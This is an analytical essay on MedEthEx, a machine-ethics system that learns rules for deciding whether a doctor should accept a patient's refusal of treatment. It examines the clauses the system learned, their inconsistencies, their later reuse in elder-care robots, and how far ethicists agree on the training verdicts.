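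Nonmaleficence and beneficence both have a differential of 4 in this case, so the learner could have used either. It used nonmaleficence because that duty comes first in the list. The early rule is therefore not evidence that preventing harm matters more than doing good.

A third condition, *favors(2, autonomy, 4)*, also fits the two examples. In case 1 the correct action does worse on autonomy, so a learner that knew nothing about ethics could conclude that the action that respects autonomy less is better. This condition is not more specific than the nonmaleficence condition, because each covers cases that the other doesn't. The learner presumably tries the first form of *favors* before the second, which amounts to assuming, sensibly, that an action is preferable because of the duties it serves well.

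If training stopped here, MedEthEx would recommend trying again in the 12 of 18 possible cases where treatment would prevent harm. It would make no recommendation in the other six, so it would never advise a doctor to accept a refusal.

### Case 2: a religious belief

In Case 2, the patient has the same infection and is offered the same antibiotic, but he refuses it because of long-standing religious beliefs. His decision is fully autonomous, and the doctor should accept it.

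The rule from case 1 fails on both new examples. It does not cover the positive example (-4, -4, 3), because accepting is worse on nonmaleficence, and it wrongly covers the negative example (4, 4, -3), so MedEthEx would advise the doctor to try again. The learner has to narrow the existing clause and add a new one.

To narrow the clause, it needs a condition that keeps the positive example from case 1, (4, 4, -2), and excludes the negative example from case 2, (4, 4, -3). The two triples have the same values for nonmaleficence and beneficence, so no threshold on either of these duties can separate them. Only autonomy is different. Trying again loses on autonomy by 2 when the patient is afraid and by 3 when he is religious:

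| Added condition | Keeps (4, 4, -2)? | Excludes (4, 4, -3)? |
|---|---|---|
| *favors(2, autonomy, 1)* | No | Yes |
| *favors(2, autonomy, 2)* | Yes | Yes |
| *favors(2, autonomy, 3)* | Yes | No |

Only the condition with *R* = 2 works. The clause now requires the first action to be at least 1 better on nonmaleficence and no more than 2 worse on autonomy.

The learner still needs a clause that covers the positive example from case 2, (-4, -4, 3), and excludes the negative example from case 1, (-4, -4, 2), in which the doctor wrongly accepts a refusal that comes from fear. Again, the triples differ only in autonomy. The clause must require a lead of at least 3 on autonomy, because a minimum of 1 or 2 would also cover the negative example and a minimum of 4 would exclude the positive one.

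After two cases, the first action supersedes the second if either of these clauses is true:

1. *favors(1, nonmaleficence, 1)* and *favors(2, autonomy, 2)*
2. *favors(1, autonomy, 3)*

Under the first clause, the doctor in the refusal dilemma should try again if treatment would prevent harm and the patient's decision is not fully autonomous. Under the second, she should accept a fully autonomous refusal whatever the consequences.

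The milder antibiotic case was not in the training set, so it serves as a test. With accepting the refusal as the first action, the triple is (-2, -2, 3), and the difference of 3 on autonomy satisfies the second clause. With the actions swapped, the triple is (2, 2, -3). Trying again is better on nonmaleficence but worse on autonomy by 3, so both clauses fail. MedEthEx therefore recommends accepting the refusal, which matches the team's answer.

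Any reasonable learner should pass this test. If a doctor should accept the refusal when the patient will probably die, she should certainly accept it when he risks only mild complications. Anderson and colleagues call this a commonsense inference. A case should be positive if every duty favours the first action at least as much as it does in a known positive case.

The two-clause rule also has a gap because of the way *favors* works. Suppose the first action is better on every duty, with the triple (4, 4, 2). It should clearly be preferable, but neither clause covers it. The first clause requires the second action to be at least equal on autonomy, and the second requires a lead of 3. The refusal dilemma never produces such a case, because trying again always does worse on autonomy. The journal version of MedEthEx avoids the gap in this clause by setting only a lower bound for each differential,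 so doing better on a duty can't make the clause false.

### What cases 3 to 5 add

After two training cases, the rule already gives the same verdict as the finished rule in 15 of the 18 cases. It recommends accepting the decision in the nine cases where it is fully autonomous, and trying again in the six where it is not fully autonomous and treatment would prevent harm. In the other three cases, the decision is not fully autonomous and no harm is at stake, and neither action supersedes the other.

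In Case 3, one of these three, a patient has a virus that must run its course. He refuses a drug that could only relieve some of his symptoms, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. The doctor should accept his decision, even though it rests on false information, because so little is at stake. The positive example is (0, -2, 2).

To cover this case, the learner needs a third clause that makes the first action preferable when it has a small lead on autonomy, but only if it doesn't lose too much on the other duties. Lowering the autonomy threshold in the second clause from 3 to 2 would cover this case, but it would also cover (-4, -4, 2), and the doctor would have to leave the frightened patient from case 1 to die.

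In case 4, where the patient denies having cancer, the first clause already gives the right answer, because trying again is better by 2 on nonmaleficence and worse by 2 on autonomy. The negative example from this case, (-2, -2, 2), still limits the new third clause. It differs from the positive example in case 3 only in nonmaleficence, so the third clause must exclude a loss of 2 on nonmaleficence while allowing a loss of 0.

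In Case 5, a man has a very large noncancerous growth on his face. Other people have repeatedly rejected him because of it, and it has harmed his career and social life. He refuses simple and safe cosmetic surgery because he has resigned himself to being an outcast. His doctor is convinced that he is refusing because of depression and that surgery could vastly improve his life. The doctor should try again to change his mind.

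The team scores this case 0 on nonmaleficence for both actions, so the first clause can't cover it. To cover the positive example, (0, 4, -2), the learner needs a fourth clause based on beneficence. The negative example from case 3, (0, 2, -2), differs only in beneficence, so the clause's threshold for that duty has to be above 2. The clause also needs a condition that excludes (4, 4, -3), because covering that example would override the religious patient's refusal. Limiting how much the first action may lose on autonomy, as the first clause does, is enough.

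The negative example in case 5 is (0, -4, 2), which differs from the positive example in case 3 only in beneficence. So the third clause must also exclude a loss of 4 on beneficence while allowing a loss of 2.

| Case | What it forces the learner to do |
|---|---|
| 3 | Add a clause for accepting a refusal that is not fully autonomous when little is at stake |
| 4 | Limit that clause's permitted loss on nonmaleficence to less than 2 |
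| 5 | Limit its permitted loss on beneficence to less than 4, and add a clause for trying again when the benefit is large |

In the refusal dilemma, the differentials for nonmaleficence and beneficence can only be 0, ±2 or ±4. A threshold of 1 therefore has the same effect as a threshold of 2, and a threshold of 3 has the same effect as a threshold of 4. The exact integers in the learned clauses reflect the learner's bias toward general rules as well as the ethicists' judgments.

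### How much the order matters

MedEthEx builds its rule from one case at a time, so an early choice could affect the result. *Refining Complete Hypotheses in ILP* (Bratko, 1999) describes a similar weakness in most ILP systems, which construct a rule clause by clause and add whichever clause looks best at the time. This can make the final rule unnecessarily long. Bratko's program, HYPER, takes a different approach to avoid this.

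The arbitrary choice of nonmaleficence in case 1 is fairly harmless. If the learner had listed beneficence first, its first clause after case 2 would have favored trying again whenever treatment would bring any benefit and the decision was not fully autonomous. Case 3 would have contradicted that clause, because relieving a few symptoms is a benefit and the doctor should still accept the refusal. If the learner then raised the beneficence threshold to 3, the clause would no longer cover case 4, and the learner would have to add a clause about nonmaleficence. It would end up with clauses on both duties, as it did in the actual run.

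This recovery depends on the later cases. If training had stopped after case 2, a different order of duties would have produced different advice for the patient with the virus and the man with the growth. A tie can therefore affect the rule if no later case settles it.

### From a learned relation to advice

Once training is over, MedEthEx gives advice by testing whether *supersedes* holds between the available actions. Anderson and colleagues use resolution for this, an automatic method of proving theorems. For the refusal dilemma, the test is simple:

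1. Take the duty differentials with accepting as the first action. If they satisfy every condition in at least one clause, accepting supersedes trying again.
2. Swap the actions and test the clauses again.
3. Recommend the action that supersedes the other, if there is one.

With more than two actions, the program would look for one that supersedes all the others.

The program has to test both orders because failing to prove that one action is preferable doesn't show that the other is. Logic programs usually treat any statement they cannot prove as false. After two training cases, MedEthEx can't prove that accepting the virus patient's refusal is preferable or that trying again is, so it has no action to recommend. The rule does not yet cover this case, so the lack of a recommendation doesn't mean that the two actions are equally good. An ethicist can supply the correct answer through the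 training module, which stores the case and uses it to refine the rule.

Because the rule consists of separate clauses, one can also see where a recommendation comes from. *GENETH*, which describes the Andersons' later and more general system, uses this to justify a machine's actions. The system can identify the clauses that led to an action and the cases from which it learned them. In MedEthEx, a doctor who asked why she should accept the refusal in the milder antibiotic case could look at the clause that requires a lead of 3 on autonomy, and then at the case that produced it, in which the patient had a lethal infection. She could then judge whether the two patients are alike in the ways that matter.

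## What the learned principle says and where it fails

MedEthEx finishes its training with a rule of four clauses. In the journal version, each clause sets a minimum for each of the three duty differentials. One action supersedes another if its differentials reach all three minimums in at least one clause. Anderson and colleagues print the clauses as formulas, without the names in the first column:

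| Clause | Nonmaleficence, at least | Beneficence, at least | Respect for autonomy, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong autonomy | -4 | -4 | 3 |
| Small stakes | -1 | -3 | -1 |
| Harm | 1 | -4 | -2 |
| Benefit | -4 | 3 | -2 |

A minimum of -4 has no effect, because no differential can be lower. Under the strong autonomy clause, an action is therefore preferable if it leads by 3 or more on autonomy, however much worse it is on the other two duties. Under the harm clause, an action is preferable if it is better on nonmaleficence by at least 1 and worse on autonomy by no more than 2. The benefit clause sets the same limit on autonomy but requires a lead of at least 3 on beneficence. An action satisfies the small stakes clause if it is not much worse than the alternative on any duty, even if it leads on none.

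Under the four clauses, a health-care worker in the refusal dilemma should try again to change the patient's mind if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to any harm or to a severe loss of benefit. Otherwise, she should accept the refusal.

The next table applies the clauses to all 18 cases. The bracketed numbers are the differentials with accepting as the first action, and the words after each recommendation name the clauses that produce it.

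| Harm that treatment would prevent | Improvement in quality of life | Fully autonomous refusal (3) | Refusal not fully autonomous (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | None (0) | Accept: strong autonomy, small stakes | Accept: small stakes |
| None (0) | Some (-2) | Accept: strong autonomy, small stakes | Accept: small stakes |
| None (0) | Significant (-4) | Accept: strong autonomy | Try again: benefit |
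| Some (-2) | None (0) | Accept: strong autonomy | Try again: harm |
| Some (-2) | Some (-2) | Accept: strong autonomy | Try again: harm |
| Some (-2) | Significant (-4) | Accept: strong autonomy | Try again: harm, benefit |
| Severe (-4) | None (0) | Accept: strong autonomy | Try again: harm |
| Severe (-4) | Some (-2) | Accept: strong autonomy | Try again: harm |
| Severe (-4) | Significant (-4) | Accept: strong autonomy | Try again: harm, benefit |

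The rule recommends accepting in 11 cases and trying again in seven. It recommends exactly one of the two in every case, so within this dilemma it passes the team's tests of consistency and completeness.

The left-hand column of recommendations adds little. The team already held that a worker must respect a competent adult's fully autonomous decision, and the strong autonomy clause restates this. The right-hand column is more interesting because there the rule sets how much must be at stake before a doctor should challenge a doubtful refusal. Some harm is enough, but a loss of benefit has to be significant.

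### Does the rule support Ross's ranking?

Anderson and colleagues write that this difference in the rule supports Ross's insight that violations of nonmaleficence should carry more weight than violations of beneficence.

The support is thin, because exchanging the roles of harm and benefit in the table changes only two of the 18 recommendations. Both concern a refusal that is not fully autonomous. The doctor should try again if treatment would prevent some harm but bring no other benefit, and accept the refusal if treatment would bring some benefit but prevent no harm.

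Only the second of these cases, the patient who refuses a drug for the symptoms of a virus, was among the training examples. In the training example closest to the first, the patient denies having cancer and stands both to suffer harm and to lose a benefit. The verdict in that example could be explained by the harm, the lost benefit or the two together, but the learner produced a clause about harm alone.

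Even if the ethicists would endorse both answers, the two duties never conflict in the 18 cases, so the program compares each of them with autonomy but never with each other.

One might try to infer the second kind of comparison from the first. Some harm outweighs the patient's doubtful autonomy, and doubtful autonomy outweighs some benefit, so some harm should outweigh some benefit. This inference assumes that the ranking of duties is transitive, and Anderson and colleagues chose inductive logic programming partly because they did not know whether it is. It also assumes that "some harm" and "some improvement" are amounts of the same size, which the definitions of the levels do not guarantee.

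Ross was also making a different comparison when he called the duty not to injure others "prima facie more binding" than the duty to help them. His examples were that we should not in general think it justifiable to kill one person to keep another alive, or to steal from one person to give alms to another. In both examples, the agent injures one person to benefit another, but the refusal dilemma involves only one patient, and the doctor injures nobody. Ross would probably have counted both of MedEthEx's welfare duties as forms of beneficence, since both concern how much good the treatment would do. On that reading, the rule shows that preventing harm matters more than improving an already tolerable life, which is plausible but is not what Ross claimed.

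In 2007 the Andersons reversed their argument and cited Ross's claim as support for the learned rule. This is reasonable if one accepts Ross's ranking on other grounds. But the two arguments cannot be used together, because the rule and the ranking would then each be evidence for the other.

### Treatments that also do harm

A small change to the dilemma produces the missing conflict between nonmaleficence and beneficence if the recommended treatment would improve the patient's life but also cause some harm or severe harm. Accepting the refusal would then be better for nonmaleficence by 2 or 4, and trying again would be better for beneficence by 2 or 4. With two kinds of refusal, this adds eight cases that MedEthEx was not designed to answer.

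In six of the eight, the four clauses recommend accepting, which seems sensible. In the other two, the treatment would significantly improve the patient's life and the refusal is not fully autonomous. Take the one with some harm:

- With accepting as the first action, the triple is (2, -4, 2). It satisfies the harm clause, so accepting supersedes trying again.
- With trying again as the first action, the triple is (-2, 4, -2). It satisfies the benefit clause, so trying again supersedes accepting.

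Under the principle, each action is ethically preferable to the other, because the harm clause doesn't limit how much benefit an action may sacrifice and the benefit clause doesn't limit how much harm an action may do. This made no difference in the original 18 cases.

The program's recommendation in such a case may depend on the order in which someone enters the actions. Anderson and colleagues write that if the first action supersedes the second, the decision procedure outputs the first as ethically preferable. If the procedure stops there, it would recommend whichever action it tested first.

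### Contradictions among the 729 triples

These two cases belong to a larger group. Anderson and colleagues did not publish a count of such cases, but the four clauses are simple enough to test on all 729 combinations of differentials. For each triple, one checks whether it satisfies any clause, then reverses all three signs and checks again. If both checks succeed, each action supersedes the other.

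| Autonomy differential | Triples | Each action supersedes the other |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 in either direction | 324 | 0 |
| 2 in either direction | 162 | 46 |
| 1 in either direction, or 0 | 243 | 105 |
| Total | 729 | 151 |

The contradictions make up about 21 percent of the triples. None occur where autonomy differs by 3 or more, because the strong autonomy clause then favours the action that respects autonomy more and no clause favours the other. They are common when the two actions respect autonomy about equally. The rule makes a recommendation on every triple.

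One of the 151 triples is (0, 0, 0), where the two actions score the same on every duty. Under the rule, each action is then preferable to the other. The remaining 150 triples form 75 pairs. The two triples in a pair represent the same comparison with the actions swapped, which reverses the signs.

In 60 of these 75 comparisons, the duties conflict, meaning that each action is better on at least one duty. An example is (1, -3, 0), where the first action is better on nonmaleficence by 1, the second is better on beneficence by 3, and the two are equal on autonomy. The first action satisfies the harm clause, and the second, whose triple is (-1, 3, 0), satisfies the benefit clause. The duties conflict in 240 of all possible comparisons, so the rule contradicts itself in a quarter of those.

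The rule's failure on the other 15 comparisons is more embarrassing, because they involve no dilemma. In (0, -1, 0), for example, the first action is worse on beneficence and equal on the other duties, so there is no reason to prefer it. It still satisfies the small stakes clause, which lets an action be worse by up to 1 on nonmaleficence, 3 on beneficence and 1 on autonomy. The better action satisfies the clause too, so the rule recommends both.

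The small stakes clause has this defect because of how the program learned it. Each of its minimums is one step above the value in a negative example that the clause had to exclude. For example, the minimum of -1 for autonomy is just high enough to exclude (0, 2, -2), in which the doctor wrongly pesters the patient who has the virus. The training data contained no example near (0, 0, 0), and the program had no rule that an action cannot be preferable to its equal.

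Raising that minimum from -1 to 1 would not change the rule's answer in any of the 18 cases, and no plainly worse action would supersede a better one. But 108 of the 729 triples would remain contradictory, mostly because of the harm and benefit clauses. The rule would also give no answer for five triples, including (0, 1, 0), where the first action is plainly better. Repairing the rule properly would require verdicts on cases in which harm and benefit conflict.

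These triples also bear on Ross's ranking. If autonomy is equal, there are 16 ways for nonmaleficence to favour one action and beneficence the other. The rule selects only the action that is better on nonmaleficence in six of them and recommends both actions in the other ten. It never selects only the action that is better on beneficence. The rule therefore leans towards Ross's ranking when extended beyond its dilemma, though no ethicist had judged a case of this kind. It does so because of its lower threshold for harm, which the program had learned by comparing harm with autonomy.

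Anderson and colleagues propose testing the rule on further cases and refining it if it marks a known wrong answer as correct. The contradictions show that the rule needs refining, even without an ethicist's judgment. Two actions cannot each be preferable to the other, so at least one of the rule's two conclusions must be false in each of the 75 comparisons. The team valued Horn clauses because they allow consistency to be checked automatically. The rule passes that check on the 18 cases but fails it on the 729.

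The team also accused Ross of inconsistency, among other faults. He could answer that a prima facie duty is not a final verdict on an act. That defense does not work for the learned rule, because "supersedes" is the final verdict.

### The conference version

The conference paper's rule gives the same answers in the 18 cases but makes a different kind of error in others. Its conditions can require the other action to be at least as good on a duty, whereas the journal version's conditions set only minimums.

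| Clause | Conference version |
|---|---|
| Strong autonomy | Better on autonomy by at least 3 |
| Small stakes | Better on autonomy; equal or worse on nonmaleficence, by less than 2; equal or worse on beneficence, by less than 4 |
| Harm | Better on nonmaleficence by at least 1; equal or worse on autonomy, by at most 2 |
| Benefit | Better on beneficence by at least 3; equal or worse on autonomy, by at most 2 |

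Suppose that one action is better than another by 1 on both nonmaleficence and autonomy and equal on beneficence, so the triple is (1, 0, 1). It is obviously the better action, but no clause recognises it:

- Its lead on autonomy is too small for the strong autonomy clause.
- The small stakes clause requires it to be no better on nonmaleficence.
- The harm clause requires it to be no better on autonomy.
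- The benefit clause requires a lead on beneficence.

The other action has the triple (-1, 0, -1). It is not better on any duty, so it satisfies no clause either, and the program makes no recommendation. If the first action had been equal on autonomy instead of better, the program would have recommended it under the harm clause. Making an action better on one duty can therefore stop the program from recommending it.

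This version's one advantage is that every clause requires a lead on some duty, so a plainly worse action can never supersede a better one. Like the journal version, it still contradicts itself on (1, -3, 0), because the harm clause ignores beneficence and the benefit clause ignores nonmaleficence. The journal version replaced gaps with contradictions, and neither version is a general rule for weighing the three duties.

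### From refusals to medication reminders

Anderson and colleagues could fairly reply that they never claimed to have a general principle. They present the clauses as a decision principle "in relation to the type of dilemma under consideration", and they conclude only that the problem of conflicting duties can be solved in a constrained domain. They still planned to investigate whether the rule works in other dilemmas with the same three duties. Contradictions among triples that a refusal can never produce therefore don't refute their claims.

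The reply is weaker when the rule is applied outside its original dilemma. The Andersons reused the rule in EthEl, their elder-care system for medication reminders. They considered the two dilemmas analogous because both involve the same duties, and notifying an overseer, most likely a doctor, takes the place of trying again. The overseer entered the greatest harm that could follow from missing a dose, the greatest benefit the drug could bring, and how many hours it would take for the harm to occur and the benefit to be lost. As the hours passed, EthEl raised the duty levels for reminding and lowered those for not reminding, until the rule favoured a reminder.

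If the levels for the two actions always move by equal amounts, this arrangement avoids most of the problem, because harm and benefit again favour the same action and their clauses cannot oppose each other. EthEl is therefore more similar to MedEthEx than one might expect from the count of 151. But this protection comes from how the system scores its actions, and a different scoring could remove it.

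A later version shows how. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give a principle for medication reminders that GenEth, their more general learning system, produced with an ethicist's help. It makes notifying the overseer preferable to not notifying if any of these conditions holds:

- the duty to minimise harm favours notifying by at least 1;
- the duty to maximise benefit favours notifying by at least 3;
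- notifying is worse by no more than 1 on harm, 3 on benefit and 1 on autonomy.

The first two conditions are the harm and benefit clauses, and the last is the small stakes clause with the same three numbers. The harm and benefit clauses no longer mention autonomy because the new scale for that duty runs only from -1 to +1, so no action can score more than 2 points below another. The strong autonomy clause is gone because it required a lead of 3, which is impossible on this scale. Apart from the narrower scales for harm and autonomy, the rule is the same as in 2006.

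It also inherits the contradictions. The new scales allow 225 triples, and applying the clauses in both directions makes each action supersede the other on 111 of them, or 49 percent. Most of these could not arise from a simple choice about whether to notify. In Anderson and Anderson's example, notifying scores +1 on harm and -1 on autonomy, and not notifying scores the reverse. The harm differential is 2, and the rule clearly favours notifying. But suppose the nurse might arrive too late to help, so somebody scores notifying 0 on harm. The differential falls to 1. Notifying still satisfies the first condition, but not notifying is now worse by only 1 on harm and better by 2 on autonomy, so it satisfies the last condition and the rule again recommends both actions.

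Because its highest level is +1, the narrower scale for autonomy also cannot distinguish a fully autonomous refusal from a doubtful one. MedEthEx gave +2 for accepting the first and +1 for accepting the second, and scoring both +1 would have changed seven of its 18 answers. On the narrower scale, a resident who refuses a drug because of long-standing religious beliefs gets the same score as one who refuses it because of a false rumour. If the drug would prevent harm, the robot notifies the overseer in both cases. This is a different moral position from the one MedEthEx learned, though one can defend it because telling a nurse about a refusal intrudes less than arguing with the patient.

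The Andersons built the reminder principle into a Nao, a small humanoid robot, and wrote in Scientific American that it used an ethical principle to determine how often to remind a patient to take medication. They also imagined an elder-care robot that repeatedly ranks all its possible actions, such as charging its batteries, fetching a book, reminding a resident and alerting a nurse, and performs the best one. Such a robot would have to compare harm to one resident with benefit to another, which is much closer to the conflict in Ross's examples than anything in the refusal dilemma.

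They describe the principle as sorting actions into groups ordered by preference, with the actions in each group equally preferable. A more charitable reading of the contradictions, then, is that two actions that supersede each other might be tied. This would be harmless in a close case, but it would also tie a plainly worse action with a better one, as in (0, -1, 0).

The ties also don't produce orderly groups. Take three actions that are equal on benefit and autonomy and have levels of +1, 0 and -1 on the duty to minimise harm. The clauses tie the first with the second and the second with the third, but they make the first strictly preferable to the third because it leads by 2. The three actions can't all belong to one group, and there is no consistent way to divide them. The published clauses cover only the choice between notifying and not notifying, so a robot that sorted a longer list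 of actions would need a principle trained on comparisons among those actions.

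## Consensus cases and learning from four or five examples

MedEthEx learned its rule from a handful of verdicts, so the rule depends heavily on their source. Anderson and colleagues drew on ten pages of *Deciding for Others*, a 1989 book on surrogate decision making by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and on the intuitions of their project's ethicist, whose views they say "reflect a general consensus". Susan Leigh Anderson was the only ethicist on the team, so one of the program's builders helped supply the correct answers.

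In 2007 the Andersons explained that they had derived the answers from Buchanan and Brock's discussion of similar cases, and had assumed that bioethicists agree on those answers. Neither 2006 paper on MedEthEx reports a panel of ethicists, a rate of agreement or a separate set of test cases.

The assumption is easier to accept for some cases than for others. Few bioethicists would force the antibiotic on the patient whose religion forbids it, but the question in MedEthEx is only whether the doctor should raise the matter again. Someone who fully accepts the patient's right to refuse might still think a probable death justifies one more conversation.

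The Andersons also gave two reasons to expect agreement in medicine. Bioethicists discuss more real cases than other ethicists do, and medicine has a goal that everyone can defend, the best possible health of the patient. In business or law, the goal may be questionable. The first reason is good, but the second doesn't help much with refusals of treatment, where the patient's health conflicts with his control over his own care.

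### Agreement on answers, levels and duties

Ethicists can agree about what a doctor should do and still give MedEthEx incompatible training cases. They must also agree on which duties to include in the description of a case and how strongly each action satisfies or violates each duty. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) describes consensus cases as ones where ethicists agree on the ethically relevant features and the right course of action. This description omits agreement on the levels of satisfaction or violation, which matter a great deal.

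For the patient who has the virus, the team scored the drug as a small benefit that prevents no harm. Another ethicist might agree that the doctor should accept the refusal, but also count several days of fever as some harm that the drug would prevent. With accepting as the first action, she would enter the case as (-2, -2, 2). The cancer patient who denies his illness has the same triple, but the correct answer in his case is to try again. No rule based on these three numbers could get both cases right, even though she and the team agree about both patients.

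A disagreement over levels can make the rule inconsistent even without a direct clash. The team treats dying a few months sooner as some harm to the cancer patient. Suppose an ethicist calls it severe harm but agrees that the doctor should try again. If the learner sets its limits as before, the small stakes clause will allow a loss of up to 3 on nonmaleficence, while the harm clause will still require a lead of only 1. The rule will then recommend both actions in two of the dilemma's 18 cases, those in which a refusal is not fully autonomous and treatment would prevent some harm and bring some benefit or none.

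Ethicists can also agree on a verdict but disagree about the duties behind it. One may want to try again with the cancer patient because he stands to lose a few months of life. Another may want to do so because he thinks a doctor owes her patient the truth about his illness, a duty MedEthEx doesn't include. The two would disagree about an equally deluded patient whom chemotherapy could not help. The second ethicist would still want to talk to him, but under the learned rule the doctor should accept his refusal.

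The team recognised that bioethicists might stop agreeing as it added more duties. It planned to add justice, the remaining duty on Beauchamp and Childress's list, partly to find out how far bioethicists agree on cases that involve justice.

### How four cases settle sixteen

The journal version of MedEthEx uses four training cases: the religious patient with the lethal infection, the patient with the virus, the cancer patient and the man with the facial growth. They can settle most of the 18 possible cases if one makes a further assumption:

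*More harm, more lost benefit or less autonomy never turns "try again" into "accept".*

The journal version's clauses respect this assumption because they set only minimums. Under it, each verdict settles other cases as well.

If the doctor should accept the religious patient's refusal when both severe harm and a significant benefit are at stake, she should accept every other fully autonomous refusal too. If she should try again with the cancer patient, she should also try again when a similarly confused patient has more to lose. The table counts each training case among the answers it settles. The last column shows how many complete sets of 18 answers remain possible.

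| Training case | Verdict | New answers settled | Sets of answers still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0 | 175 |
| Religious belief, lethal infection | Accept | 9 | 20 |
| False rumours, symptoms of a virus | Accept | 2 | 16 |
| Denial of cancer | Try again | 4 | 6 |
| Resignation to a facial growth | Try again | 1 | 3 |

The four verdicts settle 16 of the 18 answers. Without the assumption, they would settle only four.

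The assumption narrows the possible answers more than the verdicts do. With two possible answers for each of 18 cases, there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible sets of answers. The assumption cuts these to 175, a factor of about 1,500, and the verdicts then cut the 175 to three, a factor of about 58.

Ethicists would therefore have to agree on the assumption as well as on the cases. The assumption is plausible, but a patient in severe pain might be an exception. Pain can make his refusal less autonomous and further persuasion harder to bear. A doctor might reasonably leave him alone for today, even if she would keep trying to persuade a patient in less pain. MedEthEx cannot represent this because none of its levels reflect how hard the conversation is on the patient.

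The calculation also explains why the journal version could drop the conference paper's first case, the frightened patient with the lethal infection. The verdict on the cancer patient already implies that the doctor should try again with the frightened patient, who has more to lose and whose refusal is no more autonomous.

### The two cases left open

In the two remaining cases, the refusal is not fully autonomous and treatment would prevent some harm or severe harm without improving the patient's quality of life. For example, a patient might refuse tablets for high blood pressure because of a false rumour. The tablets may prevent a stroke, but they don't make him feel any better.

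The assumption rules out only one combination, in which the doctor tries again when some harm is at stake but accepts when the harm is severe. The doctor could still accept in both cases, try again in both, or try again only when the harm is severe.

The learned rule recommends trying again in both, because of its harm clause. The clause must require a lead on nonmaleficence to match the verdict on the patient with the virus, and it must limit the loss on autonomy to match the verdict on the religious patient. The training data don't require a limit on beneficence. Anderson and colleagues explain that their learner is biased towards constraining as few duties as possible, so it leaves beneficence unrestricted and the clause covers treatments that bring no benefit.

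A stricter harm clause that also required a lead of 1 on beneficence would have fitted the training cases equally well. If the other clauses had stayed the same, MedEthEx would have made no recommendation in the two open cases, and the team could have asked an ethicist about them. The team summarised the clause as "any violation of nonmaleficence", but the word "any" comes as much from the learner's preference for few conditions as from the ethicists' judgments.

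The preference is probably right when the harm is severe, since few people would want a doctor to let a patient risk a stroke because of a rumour. It is less clearly right when the harm is mild. After hearing false rumours, one patient might refuse an injection that would prevent a few days of mild illness, and another might refuse a drug that would relieve a few days of symptoms. If the doctor scores the first case as harm prevented and the second as benefit gained, MedEthEx's advice is to argue with the first patient and accept the second patient's refusal. There may be a good reason to treat them differently, but there is none in the training cases.

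If the team had replaced the cancer patient with someone who risked some harm but would lose no other benefit, and the ethicist had said to try again, four verdicts would have settled all 18 cases.

Four cases can therefore be enough, but of the 3,060 ways to choose four of the 18 cases, only this one settles every answer in the learned rule. The team's own selection shares three cases with it, which is very good for a set chosen by hand. The selection works well because its cases lie close to where the verdict changes. The virus and the facial growth differ by one step of benefit, and the virus and the cancer by one step of harm. Whoever picked them had to know roughly where the boundary lay, and so had already done part of the learning.

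### What the remaining cases show

Anderson and colleagues write that MedEthEx needed only four training cases to produce a principle that "covered the remaining cases", and they take this as support for their approach. By their count, the strong autonomy clause covers eight of the 14 remaining cases, the small stakes clause covers one, and the harm clause covers five. They credit the benefit clause with the last remaining cases, but the other three clauses already account for all 14. The benefit clause adds only the case of the man with the facial growth, from which the program learned it.

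Twelve of the 14 answers follow from the four verdicts together with the assumption about harm, benefit and autonomy, so any method that respected the assumption would have got them right. Only the two open cases could have been answered either way, and one of those is hardly controversial. This leaves roughly one answer as evidence that the learner can extend ethicists' judgments beyond what simple deduction gives.

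Even that answer had no outside check. The rule covers a case if its recommendation matches what the team considered correct, and the team relied on the same sources throughout. The journal paper doesn't report whether the team wrote down all 18 answers before seeing the rule.

The result also doesn't measure accuracy on new dilemmas. Once a doctor has entered the levels, there are only 18 possible inputs, and the team had considered all of them. The uncertainty lies in assigning the levels. Two doctors may score the same patient differently, and outside bioethicists who read about him may not give the verdict that his scores produce. One could test this by giving the bioethicists descriptions of patients without the integers and asking separately for the levels and the right action. The 2006 result establishes the narrower claim that the method can express one ethicist's view of a small,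 closed dilemma as a short rule that people can read and check.

### A later test with five ethicists

The Andersons eventually asked five other ethicists to take part in what they call an Ethical Turing Test. Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by comparing its answers with a person's, and this version compares a machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. The Andersons wrote 28 multiple-choice questions covering four kinds of dilemma. GenEth, their later learning system, had produced a principle for each kind. One of the four was MedEthEx's question of whether to accept a refusal or try again.

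The five ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or about 88 percent. This is encouraging, but about 60 percent of the questions were cases the system had been trained on, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with it every time. Without her answers, the agreement rate is 95 of 112, or about 85 percent. The other four disagreed with the system on three, three, four and seven questions.

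A majority sided with the system on every question, which the Andersons regard as showing a consensus. All five ethicists agreed on 17 questions, and there were 17 dissenting answers across the other 11. Since no question had more than two dissenters, five must have had one and six must have had two. The project's ethicist never dissented, so the four outside ethicists split evenly on those six questions, about a fifth of the total, which makes the consensus rather weak.

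The most contested of the four dilemmas was the one about refusing treatment. In 2006 the team had chosen medicine partly because they expected more agreement there than in other areas of applied ethics. The four dilemmas are not an exact test of that expectation, since the other three concerned reminders to take medication, search and rescue, and assisted driving, and five people are too few to settle the matter. But this is the only evidence from outside ethicists that the Andersons report about MedEthEx's type of dilemma, and it suggests the original assumption was optimistic.

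They suggest that agreement would improve if the questions brought out the relevant ethical features more clearly, and it probably would. But ethicists might disagree about which features matter and how much is at stake, and questions that state both would not reveal that disagreement. Higher agreement on such questions would support the rule for weighing duties but would not test the scoring of real patients.

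### Advice only where ethicists agree

In *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, Wallach (2007) found the program's logic rather lovely but called its domain "a very confined ethical universe". He counts 16 cases rather than 18, perhaps leaving out the two that are hardly dilemmas. The team confined the domain on purpose, but a few examples are enough because it is so small, so the program's success is little evidence of how many examples a larger domain would need.

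Relying on experts is a separate problem. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* points out that experts in normative ethics are sometimes deeply divided, and that machine ethics has no benchmarks and no agreement on what the correct outputs are. More than half of the systems it reviews had only an informal evaluation or none, so MedEthEx was not unusual. The survey lists the 2006 program among those tested against experts, but this seems too generous, because the 2006 papers describe an expert who supplies the answers for training and report no later comparison with anyone else's answers.

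The Andersons reply that machines should not make decisions where ethicists have no consensus. They think this is a minor restriction, because we are more likely to agree about how machines should treat us than about how people should treat each other. The survey partly supports them, since it found widespread agreement about ordinary situations among both experts and the public. But MedEthEx's dilemma is about how a doctor should treat a patient, and the Andersons expect less agreement on questions of that kind.

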